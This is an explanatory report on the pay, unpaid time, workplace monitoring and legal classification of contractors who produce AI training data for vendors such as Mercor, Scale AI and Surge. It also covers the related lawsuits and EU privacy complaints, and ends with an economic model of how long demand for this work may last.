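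effective wage = (hourly rate × paid hours) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

If she earns $50 an hour for 20 hours and spends another five unpaid, she makes $1,000 in 25 hours, or $40 an hour.

Taxes and health insurance reduce the effective wage further. In the United States, an employee and her employer each pay 7.65% of her wages toward Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programs, up to certain limits. A contractor pays both shares, so she owes about $141 on $1,000, compared with $77 for an employee. This lowers her effective wage to about $34.40, before an income tax deduction that returns part of the difference. If she also buys health insurance for $500 a month and works 50 weeks a year, her effective wage falls to about $29.60. A hospital doctor insured through her main job would not have this expense.

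Unpaid time lowers a contractor's hourly earnings most on short projects, because most of it comes at the start. Suppose a contractor spends ten unpaid hours qualifying for a project that pays $50 an hour. If the project lasts 200 hours, she still averages nearly $48 an hour, counting the unpaid time. If the client cancels it after two eight-hour days, she averages less than $31. A project's likely length can therefore matter as much to her as its hourly rate, but she may have no way to learn it when she signs the contract.

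### A survey of US data workers

The most detailed public evidence on unpaid time comes from generalists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, 160 US data workers completed it, and the researchers interviewed 15 of them. More respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize than for other vendors, and many rated search results or chatbot answers. Only a few worked for firms such as Mercor.

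Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The median was $21 an hour for full-time employees, $14.60 for part-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors, who would have needed more than full-time employees to make up for taxes and benefits. Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid.

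Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. For a worker with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would lower effective hourly pay to $13.59, and eight would lower it to $11.76. More than half of all respondents were paid nothing for qualification tests. Training was unpaid for 56% of contractors, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

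Some workers also lost pay because of time limits. A Telus worker said that if he took ten minutes to review a video and the system allotted five, he was paid for five. At the $14 an hour that several Telus workers reported, such a task would pay $7 an hour. On some projects at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, tasks expired at the time limit and workers who hadn't finished got nothing for them.

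An advanced degree did not always bring better pay. One respondent with a PhD said a vendor had recruited biology experts and then given them the same work as everyone else. The respondent thought companies were exploiting people whose degrees did not lead to jobs. But not everyone wanted to leave. Many liked setting their own hours, and for some, a disability or caring for a relative made other jobs impractical.

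The survey cannot show what data workers earn in general. The organizers advertised it on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints or ties to the union were probably more likely to answer. The contractors' median pay is based on only 21 people, after the researchers excluded two with much higher pay. The text is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of contractors as 19% in one passage and 23% in another. The results are better evidence that unpaid waiting and testing happen at several large vendors than of how common they are. They provide very little information about the doctors and lawyers Mercor recruits.

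### Pay in Egypt and Kenya

The gap between specialist rates and ordinary data work is much wider internationally. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who do small online tasks such as labelling images and transcribing audio. These workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01. Their platform income averaged $58.76 a month, less than half the minimum wage, mainly because they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. Some workers believed that hiding their qualifications helped them get tasks, and one asked whether it would be better not to mention an engineering degree.

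Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers through a workers' collective for *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Somebody who earned $250 a month for 50 hours a week would make about $1.15 an hour. Most of the workers labelled data or moderated content. Two-thirds had to look at graphic material, and they did not seem to earn more for it.

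Neither group does the same job as a US lawyer writing a rubric, which explains part of the difference in pay, but another part may come from living in a poorer country. An Egyptian respondent said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, but this is one worker's impression, and nobody seems to have checked it by comparing pay for identical work.

### When rates fall

In November 2025 Mercor cancelled a project called Musen and, hours later, offered to rehire its contractors for similar work at a lower rate. The contractors had been reviewing video and audio from Reels, Meta's short-video service, according to a video report by Forbes, which spoke to five of them.

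*World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), citing Business Insider, reports that the old rate was $21 an hour and the new rate, on a project called Nova, was $16. That is a cut of 24%, or $100 a week for someone working 20 hours. Mercor told contractors that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". According to Futurism, managers had told them that the client was happy and had extended the project until the end of the year.

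About 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, according to Futurism, but fewer may have been there when it ended. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of data workers and took them back for much less. Forbes and Business Insider both reported the lower offer, so the pay cut is well supported, but it is unclear how many people took the new work.

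The evidence of a pay cut at Outlier is much weaker. According to a December 2025 investigation relayed by the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, effective pay had fallen from about $50 an hour to about $20. Workers also reported 40 hours of unpaid onboarding. A contractor would then need to work 160 paid hours to bring her effective wage up to 80% of the advertised rate. One project allowed three minutes of work every two days, for 99 cents. That works out to almost $20 an hour, but a contractor would earn less than $15 a month.

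Rates can also rise. In 2023, pay for people who rated Google's search results rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 after a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union. Musen's contractors had no such organization to bargain for them, and each had to decide alone whether to accept $16.

### Buyers' power over pay

A vendor can cut pay without losing many workers if those workers have few good alternatives. Economists call this monopsony power, a buyer's ability to pay workers less than their output is worth. A vendor can have this power even when other companies hire for the same work, because workers may be slow to leave if searching takes time or another employer would make them qualify again.

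The usual measure is the elasticity of labor supply, which is the percentage by which the work on offer to a buyer rises when that buyer raises pay by 1%. Let *v* be what an hour of work is worth to the buyer, *w* the wage and *ε* the elasticity. If the buyer raises the wage by 1%, it gains *ε*% more hours, each worth *v* − *w* after wages, but it also pays 1% more for all the hours it was already buying. The most profitable wage is where the gain equals the cost:

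*ε* × (*v* − *w*) = *w*, so *w* = *v* × *ε* ÷ (1 + *ε*)

A buyer facing an elasticity of 4 pays 80% of what the work is worth, and one facing an elasticity of 1 pays half. In a perfectly competitive market, the elasticity is infinite because a buyer that paid slightly less than the market wage would lose all its workers, and wages equal the full value of the work.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues measured this elasticity on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018; journal version 2020). They used machine learning on a large set of task listings to predict, from each task's other features, what it would pay and how quickly workers would take it. Then they checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted, which helps to separate the effect of pay from the effect of a task being difficult or dull. They also reanalysed five experiments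 that had assigned different payments at random, so pay did not depend on how difficult or dull the task was.

Both methods gave elasticities of about 0.1, so a 10% raise attracted only about 1% more work. By the formula, a requester using all of its power over pay would then pay about 9% of what the work was worth. Requesters may have paid more than this, since the formula assumes that they knew how little a raise increased the amount of work done and took full advantage of it. Many probably copied the prices of similar tasks instead.

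Workers had thousands of tasks to choose from but little bargaining power. One reason may be that searching takes time. Krista Pawloski, a Mechanical Turk worker who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, described "a lot more hunting" for good work, none of it paid. She also said that good tasks "go really quickly". That doesn't fit well with the idea that pay hardly matters, unless workers also judge a task by how pleasant it is or how reliably the requester pays.

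If Musen's contractors had responded as little to pay as workers on Mechanical Turk did, Mercor would have lost less than 3% of their hours by cutting pay from $21 to $16. The comparison is loose, since the study covered small tasks that could take less than a minute and pay as little as a cent, and a contractor thinks harder about a job that might last months. Still, contractors who had been counting on the work until the end of the year had little time to find something else.

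Many experts are in a stronger position. A cardiologist who normally earns $180 an hour can ignore an offer of $90 and see patients or take the evening off. micro1 reports premiums of 15 to 25% over professionals' main jobs, which suggests that vendors often have to beat what experts already earn. The cardiologist can also apply elsewhere. AITraining.jobs compares 15 vendors for medicine alone, and Handshake's rapid growth has made it a serious competitor to Mercor for the same people. Mercor's rising average rate is consistent with this competition, but it could also mean that Mercor is hiring more people from highly paid professions.

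However, vendors' rates differ more than we would expect if experts could move freely between them. If a US resident could get $114 for the same work that another vendor buys for $37, the vendor paying $37 should soon run out of applicants. Either jobs in the same category differ more than they appear to, or many people don't know about the better-paid ones or can't get them. An expert also earns nothing from a high rate if the vendor has no hours for her.

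Several vendors may also depend on the same few labs. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's top customers. If one of them lowers what it pays for legal tasks, an expert who switches vendors may find that every offer has fallen. But labs also compete to build better models, so each has a reason to pay more for scarce work. Mercor has told investors that its customers also include newer labs, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

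Experts in the same profession can also have different alternatives to this work. Tangermann mentions Sara Kubik, a lawyer who supplements her income through Mercor, and Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who took up the work after losing his job in 2024. A vendor probably has much more power over someone in his position, however experienced, than over a professional who only wants extra money. An unemployed lawyer may be as easy to underpay as a generalist until she finds another job.

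An elasticity of 0.1 is therefore probably far too low for employed doctors and lawyers, but it may be more accurate for people who depend on the work. A vendor could measure the elasticity for both groups by randomly offering different rates to equally qualified people and recording who accepted. Vendors already have the applicants and records to do this, but no public study has used them to estimate the elasticity for experts.

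## How contract work is controlled and whether it counts as employment

A company owes its employees a minimum wage, overtime pay and other protections that it does not owe to an independent contractor, whom the law treats as running her own business. Calling a worker a contractor in her contract does not settle the question, because courts also consider how she actually works, especially how much the company controls her. Workers have accused several data vendors of misclassification, which means treating someone as a contractor when she is legally an employee.

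### From the interview to the last task

For *You Could Be Next* (2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, including Katya, the former journalist who wrote model answers for Mercor. An AI called Melvin conducted her job interview and asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor also has a small percentage of applicants share their screens and show their work, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

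The contracts limit what workers can say about the job. One Mercor agreement let a contractor describe her work only in general terms, such as providing expertise in her field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Managers use code names for projects, and some workers are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent code names for those code names. Workers who find out which lab is the client are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

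Secrecy protects the labs' plans, which the breach at Mercor put at risk, but it also weakens workers' bargaining position. Matthew McMullen, an operations executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that workers who can't prove what they have done "can't demand what they're worth". A generalist whose best qualification is two years of writing good rubrics may have nothing to show the next vendor, whereas a lawyer can still point to her years in practice.

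Software tracks contractors as they work. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, worked for Mercor under a program called Insightful, which monitored everything he did on his computer and timed him to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. If he typed nothing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Typing is an awkward measure of expert work, since a lawyer may need an hour to read a contract before she types anything.

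Mercor says the software makes sure that contractors work during the hours they bill and don't use AI to judge AI. The Lowdown Blog reports that the company has caught some of them using AI this way. Mercor's concern is reasonable, but pressure to work quickly can make cheating more tempting. The target time for a retail expert who wrote tasks to defeat models fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned Insightful off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

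Chris saw people mention in the project's chat that they had gone over the time target on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. So he began switching the timer off while he read instructions, and when he reached the target he kept working for free. Mercor's records would then have shown him meeting his targets, which gave managers no reason to think the targets were too short.

Reviewers also check the work for quality, and workers mostly have to guess how each platform combines speed and quality. A Texan with a master's degree in divinity taught voice models to answer with suitable feeling on DataAnnotation Tech, Surge AI's platform. One morning he found no tasks on his dashboard, and the support button no longer worked. He wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped, but nobody told him. Empty dashboards are so common on the platform that workers call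 this "the dash of death".

The labs cause some of this instability. A lab may notice that its model is weak at chemistry and order a batch of chemistry tasks. It then pauses the project while it trains the model on them, and may return with new instructions that make each task take longer. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or tries to make workers go faster. A senior employee of a large vendor told Dzieza that vendors avoid making promises to workers because labs keep the vendors "in the dark".

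Vendors have little reason to limit how many people they sign up, because an AI interviewer can interview thousands of applicants cheaply and idle contractors cost almost nothing. A surplus of approved workers also ensures that somebody is always ready to start. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone would drop what they were doing (Katya left dinners) and compete for the tasks until they ran out.

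Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said that a project can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Scale AI said that contributors "choose when and how much they work", according to Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who spent two years studying Scale's platform Outlier, disagrees and says that people work "when the platform wants you to".

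A contractor can usually turn down a task but can't make the vendor offer one. This matters little to an emergency physician earning extra money on free evenings, but for someone like Chris, who had no other income, refusing a task could mean a week without pay. Many workers value the flexibility, and some earn well. One playwright in Dzieza's investigation was making $10,000 a month. His interviews can't show how common Chris's experience is, since workers who had lost other jobs may have had more reason to talk. But his sources include both workers and managers at data vendors, and both groups describe work stopping suddenly.

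### The complaints against Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints about how Scale AI monitors Outlier's workers. Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Each complaint concerns one worker. Two went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the French, Italian and Dutch authorities received one each. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that a company with a main office in the European Union would normally answer to a single lead authority. Scale has no such office, so the authorities can each investigate and could reach different conclusions.

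The complaints make three allegations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They concern trackers on Outlier's website, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data.

A tracker is code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to another company. noyb says that trackers on Outlier sent companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook details about people as they worked, such as their internet addresses and which page they had open. Facebook's owner, Meta, also owns 49% of Scale. According to a Reuters report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), up to 19 trackers followed workers, and their keystrokes and mouse movements were recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, the Paris research group Le Bonniec belongs to, found that the record could be turned into a video replay of an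 entire work session.

To verify their identity, workers must send an identity document and a video of their face to a company called Persona. According to the complaints, Outlier repeated these checks without explaining why, and four workers who asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 received no answer.

DiPLab also studied how Outlier gets people to work faster. Citing interviews with workers, Le Bonniec said Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who slept for eight of those hours would have less than five minutes per task, and the bonus would add only 50 cents to a dollar per task. He compared the bonuses to the game-like incentives for which, he said, Italy's authority fined the delivery company Glovo in 2021. noyb has asked the regulators to fine Scale and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

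The next day, Scale called the allegations unfounded and inaccurate, and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale told Reuters in a longer reply that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and ensures that it pays people accurately. It also said that it does not sell contributors' personal data or use that data to train customers' models.

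Outlier's own documents confirm some of the monitoring but don't establish that it is illegal. According to Popular AI, a notice from August 2026 says that on some projects a tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include private messages or other browser tabs. Scale normally deletes the images after seven days and may keep video for 90 days. An automated detection can lead Scale to withhold pay or suspend an account, in severe cases after a single image. Scale says this tool records keystrokes only if they are visible on the screen, but that doesn't address the allegation about trackers, which are separate software.

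Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. One ground is consent, which must be freely given, and that is hard to show if a worker who refuses loses paid work. Another is legitimate interests, which requires the company to weigh its needs against the person's rights. Scale stressed in its public reply that contributors agree to its practices, but the August notice gives legitimate interests, not consent, as the ground for screen monitoring. A worker who refuses monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

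Scale's case looks strongest for some kind of identity check. AlgorithmWatch found verified Outlier accounts on sale and reports that people buy them because Outlier pays each country's customary rates, so an account registered in Europe can earn much more. Repeated checks could catch the buyers. But the law sets stricter conditions for using facial data to identify people, so Scale would have to justify both using that data and how often it repeats the check.

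Advertising trackers are harder to defend, because preventing fraud does not require telling TikTok which page a worker has open. EU law also generally requires consent for trackers that a website doesn't need to function. The unanswered requests may be the easiest allegation to prove. A company normally has one month to answer a request and can extend that to three months in complicated cases, so even a request from the end of May should have had an answer by the end of August. Unless Scale can show that it replied or had a valid reason not to, it missed the deadline.

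As of November 3, no regulator had established wrongdoing. The authorities could order Scale to change its practices or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Neither would make Outlier's workers employees, since privacy law protects contractors too. But a detailed record of how closely a company watches its workers could help them argue in a case that they are employees.

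### A lawyer under California's ABC test

California has one of the strictest tests of who is an employee. Its Supreme Court adopted the test in 2018 in a case about Dynamex, a delivery company, and the legislature wrote it into a statute the next year. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves all three of these points:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact.
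- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind as the work.

A hypothetical lawyer in Oakland has her own small practice and writes rubrics for a data vendor 15 hours a week at $100 an hour. She chooses which evenings to work and may refuse projects. The vendor times her with monitoring software, sets a target of five hours per task, tells her how to write criteria and has reviewers return work that does not follow the instructions.

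The vendor could first argue that she is exempt from the test. The statute excludes several licensed professionals, including lawyers practising law and doctors providing medical services to a healthcare organization. For them, courts use an older, more flexible test that weighs many factors, above all the company's right to control the work. The vendor would say that it is paying for her legal judgment. She would reply that she has no client and gives nobody legal advice, and that a lawyer without a California license could do the same job. Her argument seems better, but a court could disagree. The exemption does not cover economists or chemists doing similar work.

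Part A could go either way. The vendor would point out that she chooses her hours and projects and that nobody tells her what the right legal answer is. A company can also check a contractor's finished work without controlling how she does it, as a homeowner might inspect a new roof. But few homeowners time a roofer to the second or question his pauses. The software, target times and detailed instructions all suggest control over how she works.

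Part B is the hardest part of the test for the vendor to meet. In *Dynamex*, the court gave the example of a shop that hires a plumber to fix a leak, which is outside the usual course of the shop's business. But when a clothing company hires someone to sew dresses at home from its cloth and patterns, that work is part of its usual business. The lawyer looks much more like the dressmaker, since the vendor sells training data and she produces it to the vendor's instructions.

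A vendor could answer that it is a marketplace or recruiter and that the work is between the lawyer and the lab. Mercor did begin as a recruiting site, and sometimes it only supplies people whom the customer then manages. Uber made a similar argument, that it was a technology company and not a transport company, but California judges were not convinced. The argument is weakest when a vendor builds a dataset at its own expense and sells it to several labs, as Mercor sometimes does, because the vendor then owns a product that the lawyer helped to make.

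Her law practice helps the vendor on part C only if writing rubrics counts as the same kind of work as practising law. The vendor's case would be stronger if she also advertised rubric writing and sold it to several customers. *Dynamex* requires an independent business that actually exists, so it isn't enough that she could start one. An employee of a large law firm would be even less likely to satisfy part C. Workers suing Mercor have called their work "an entirely new kind of work" that the company trains them to do and that they can't do anywhere else. The claim that they can't do it anywhere else is overstated, because Handshake, micro1 and others buy much the same work. Still, employees also move between companies when they change jobs.

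The vendor has to prove all three parts, so failing part B alone would make the lawyer an employee, even if she had complete freedom over how she worked. Her 15-hour week and other income would not change that. But California's wage laws mainly protect people who work in California, and most contract experts live elsewhere.

### The federal test

The Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the US minimum wage and overtime rules, uses a looser test called economic reality. The test is whether a worker depends on the company for work or is really in business for herself. The lawyer could count as dependent on the vendor even if her practice made her rich, because dependence doesn't require needing the money.

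A rule that the US Labor Department adopted in 2024 lists six factors for deciding this, and none of them automatically outweighs the others. Applied to the lawyer in Oakland, they give a mixed result:

- **Opportunity for profit or loss.** She can earn more only by working more hours, so this points toward employment.
- **Investment.** She supplies a laptop, while the vendor supplies the platform and finds the customers. This also points toward employment.
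- **Permanence.** Her projects may end in any week, which suggests contracting. The rule discounts this if the gaps come from the nature of the vendor's business and not from her own choices.
- **Control.** The evidence is mixed, as it is under part A of California's test.
- **Importance to the business.** The vendor couldn't sell training data without people to write them, so this points toward employment.
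- **Skill and initiative.** She is highly skilled, but she uses that skill to complete assigned tasks and not to run a business that serves the vendor.

A 2021 rule gave most weight to two factors, control and the opportunity for profit or loss. It also treated setting one's own schedule and working for competitors as signs of independence, so the lawyer would have a weaker case for employee status. In May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop using the 2024 rule, although private lawsuits could still rely on it. In February 2026 the department proposed a rule similar to the 2021 one.

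The change might matter less in court than it seems to, because judges have their own precedents on economic reality and do not have to follow the department's reading of the law. But a department that counts fewer workers as employees will also investigate fewer companies, which leaves more of the enforcement to workers and their lawyers.

### The European presumption

The EU Platform Work Directive also puts a burden of proof on the platform, but only after the worker, or an authority acting on her behalf, points to facts that indicate direction and control under national law and practice. The law then presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves that she is not.

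Suppose a physicist in Milan writes tasks for Outlier. As evidence of employment, she could cite the screen captures, the automated penalties and the way Outlier releases tasks. Scale might respond that she chooses her hours and can work for anybody else. Italian law determines whether her facts are enough to trigger the presumption of employment, so a physicist in Vienna with the same working conditions might get a different result. In California, the presumption would apply without her having to show these facts first.

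The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies to platforms based outside the EU too. It gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write its rules into national law. Some already had a presumption of employment, including Spain, which introduced one for delivery riders in 2021, and Belgium and Portugal, whose broader rules for platform workers took effect in 2023. If a state is late, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law to fit it as far as they can. For contracts that began before the deadline, the directive's presumption applies only from December 2 onward.

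Other parts of the directive may matter more to experts who want to remain self-employed, because they protect people regardless of employment status. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons and review the decision if the worker asks. Surge's "dash of death", in which a worker finds an empty dashboard and gets no explanation, would break these rules if it happened to someone they cover. Outlier could still use software to flag a suspicious screen image, but the software could not suspend the worker on its own.

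Labor lawyers have long criticized the GDPR for relying on individuals to enforce their own rights, which is hard for a worker who fears losing her next project. The directive also gives workers' representatives rights to information about the automated systems. In principle, the representatives could ask how Outlier ranks people without any worker having to complain.

### The lawsuits

Most of the early cases are in California, where the law is most favorable to workers. The table lists the main wage and classification claims, together with a federal investigation that never reached court.

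| Company | Court or agency | Claim or subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | San Francisco Superior Court; suits filed December 2024 and January 2025 | Scale misclassified workers and underpaid them | Settlement under way in March 2026, according to Dzieza |
| Scale AI | US Labor Department | Compliance with federal wage law | Department dropped the investigation in May 2025 |
| Surge AI | San Francisco Superior Court; filed May 2025 | Surge misclassified workers and did not pay them for training | No settlement reported as of March 2026 |
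| Mercor | Three class actions in the six months to March 2026 | Mercor misclassified workers while exercising "extraordinary control" over them | No settlement reported as of March 2026 |

The claims in these suits are allegations. Workers would get some money from a settlement, but it would not decide whether they were employees, and companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The Labor Department dropped its investigation of Scale, but that does not show that Scale followed the law.

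Some claims also concern how much workers know before they accept a project. According to a suit filed against Mercor in December 2025, which Dzieza describes, one man accepted a project and then found that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing his account. A contractor who runs a real business can normally ask what a job involves before agreeing to it, so the allegation is relevant to control as well as decency.

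Mercor's pay cut on its project for Meta also shows why classification matters. In November 2025, it offered $16 an hour for the new version of the project, when California's minimum wage was $16.50. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in states whose minimum wage was above the project's rate but would let people already on the project continue there. The minimum wage did not apply to those workers if they were genuine contractors, but if they were employees, Mercor owed those in California at least 50 cents more an hour, or $10 for a 20-hour week.

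A worker would rarely sue alone over $10 a week, or even a few hundred dollars for unpaid training. A class action makes such claims practical by combining thousands of them. If 20,000 people were each owed $500, the case would be worth $10 million. Companies therefore often use contracts in which workers waive class actions and agree to take disputes to private arbitration one by one, and US federal law usually allows this. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites a Brazilian investigation that found such a waiver in the terms of a platform used for Google's work.

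Glenn Danas is a partner at Clarkson, a law firm that represents workers suing Scale and similar platforms. He estimates that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do this data work, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. Danas compares the vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago but thinks that data workers may be easier to replace. A driver has to be in the same city as the passengers, but a vendor could respond to a legal defeat in California by hiring elsewhere. The supervisor's message about the $16 rate suggests that Mercor already considers state law when deciding where to recruit.

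That threat is weaker against experts, because their work is much harder for a vendor to move to another state or country than general chatbot ratings. Someone who writes rubrics on California employment law probably practises in California, and a lab that wants to sell to American hospitals needs doctors who know how those hospitals work.

### What a win would change

The lawyer in Oakland would gain less from becoming an employee than the size of these lawsuits might suggest. She earns $1,500 a week for 15 paid hours. Suppose she also spends two unpaid hours a week reading instructions and taking tests. Federal law usually compares the minimum wage with average pay over the whole week. Hers would be about $88 an hour, so the vendor would owe her nothing more under federal law. California requires pay for every hour, so under state law the vendor would owe her at least the minimum wage for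 the two unpaid hours. At the 2026 rate of $16.90, that is $33.80 a week, which a court might double.

If her total income stayed below the Social Security cap, she would save about $97 a week in payroll taxes before deductions, because the vendor would pay half. California would also entitle her to at least one hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked, or 26 hours over 52 weeks, worth $2,600, or $50 a week. She could claim work expenses, and she might qualify for unemployment benefits if the vendor ended her project. She probably wouldn't get health insurance, because federal law requires large employers to offer it only to people who average at least 30 hours a week.

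At 15 hours a week, she would earn no overtime unless she worked more than eight hours in one day. If she worked long weeks, the vendor might claim the federal overtime exemption for practising lawyers. It would have to argue that writing rubrics is the practice of law, the same argument it would use to avoid the ABC test. An accountant or scientist paid by the hour would usually be entitled to overtime, because most professional exemptions apply only to people on a salary.

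Someone in Chris's position could gain much more as an employee. Suppose he earned $21 an hour and worked 60 hours in a week when managers were pushing to finish a project. He would normally receive time and a half for the last 20 hours, an extra $210. The vendor would also have to pay for hours that it knew, or should have known, he was working with the timer off. Employees in the United States, unlike genuine contractors, also have a legal right to organize, which would protect them if they joined a union campaign.

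Payroll tax and sick leave for the lawyer would cost the vendor about $165 a week, or 11% of her pay. If Mercor had to pay the same extra 11% for every contractor, its gross margin would fall from 33% to about 26%. The real cost would be lower because California law does not cover most of its contractors, or higher if insurance and administration proved expensive. Past violations could cost far more, because California lets workers claim several years of unpaid wages and penalizes deliberate misclassification at $5,000 to $25,000 per violation.

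A vendor might recover some of the cost by charging labs more or paying workers less. If it cut the lawyer's rate from $100 to $90, its total cost for her would stay about the same, and she would receive part of her pay as tax savings and sick leave instead of cash. A vendor couldn't make the same cut for workers already close to the minimum wage, so they have more to gain from a ruling.

Some experts have good reasons to prefer contract work. A doctor insured through a hospital job may want cash more than benefits. Contractors can deduct business expenses and put more money into some kinds of retirement account. A law firm may also be more willing to let an associate do occasional freelance work than take a job with a second employer.

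The law would not require employees to work fixed hours, so a vendor could still let them choose. But the vendor would have less reason to hire so many people. Suppose paid training and paperwork cost $1,000 for each new employee. Eight people working five hours a week would cost the vendor $8,000 to take on, while one person working 40 hours would cost $1,000. Katya, who applied for a job at a coffee shop because she wanted to know her hours from week to week, might be glad to be the one working 40 hours. But the vendor might no longer hire a cardiologist who wants five hours of work on a Sunday.

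## How long the demand for experts will last and what it does to their professions

Better terms help experts little if their work is about to end. One view is that most of this work will end, because labs stop paying experts to teach a model a skill once it has learned it. Another is that the work will continue, because laws, tools and professional standards keep changing and someone will always have to keep models up to date.

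Demand for experts could end early because a lab can easily copy the skills it pays for. A law firm has to teach each new associate to spot a liability cap, but once a model can do it, so can every copy of that model, and the lab can use the same tasks to train the next version. In The Information, Palazzolo writes that the data startups' "moment in the sun may soon be about to pass", partly because, she argues, they have no lasting advantage over competitors. That is bad for their investors but need not hurt experts, who could do the same work for another vendor.

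Total demand could grow for years even if labs had to teach each skill only once. If labs start 100 three-month projects every month, 300 are running at any time. If they start 200 every month, 600 are running, though each project still lasts three months. The boom would end only when labs ran out of skills worth paying for, but they might finish with an individual expert's field long before that.

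### The "No Last Mile" model

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the opposite account. The title means that there is no final stretch of human work after which automation is complete.

Ansari and colleagues imagine an economy in which most people produce ordinary goods and services. The rest do "structured human-data work", which includes writing rubrics, testing models, auditing their output and dealing with cases they can't handle. This work adds to a capability stock, which stands for everything AI can do reliably. Ordinary workers produce more as the stock grows.

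The stock also loses value over time. A new model or software tool can break a test that used to work, users can start asking new kinds of questions, and organizations or lawmakers can change what counts as a good answer. For example, a rubric on California wage law written in 2025 might have given points for a minimum wage of $16.50 an hour. The minimum rose to $16.90 in 2026, so training a model with the old rubric would have taught it the wrong answer.

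The model works out how many people the economy would employ in data work once everything had settled down. Let *D* be the number of data workers, *P* the number of ordinary workers, *k* the capability stock, *e* the capability that one data worker adds in a year, and *Y* total output. The other symbols are:

- *d*, the fraction of the capability stock that goes out of date each year
- *g*, the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%
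- *a*, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings
- *r*, the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth for each year that people have to wait for it

The stock stays constant when data workers add as much as goes out of date, so *e* × *D* = *d* × *k*. An ordinary worker earns (1 − *a*) × *Y* ÷ *P*. One more unit of capability raises yearly output by *g* × *Y* ÷ *k*, and dividing by (*r* + *d*) gives its value over all the years it lasts. A data worker earns *e* times that value. People would switch jobs if one kind of work paid better, so the two wages must be equal. Solving for the share of all workers who do data work, *s* = *D* ÷ (*D* + *P*), gives

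*s* = *gd* ÷ (*gd* + (1 − *a*)(*r* + *d*))

The table uses *a* = 1/3, *r* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.1 to show how the share depends on depreciation.

| Capability that goes out of date each year (*d*) | *gd* | (1 − *a*)(*r* + *d*) | Share of labor in data work (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.167 | 10.7% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.067 | 7.0% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 2.4% |
| 0% | 0 | 0.033 | 0% |

If capability lasted forever, the economy would eventually need no more data work, as the one-time account predicts. But if even 1% of capability went out of date each year, one worker in 41 would still do this work.

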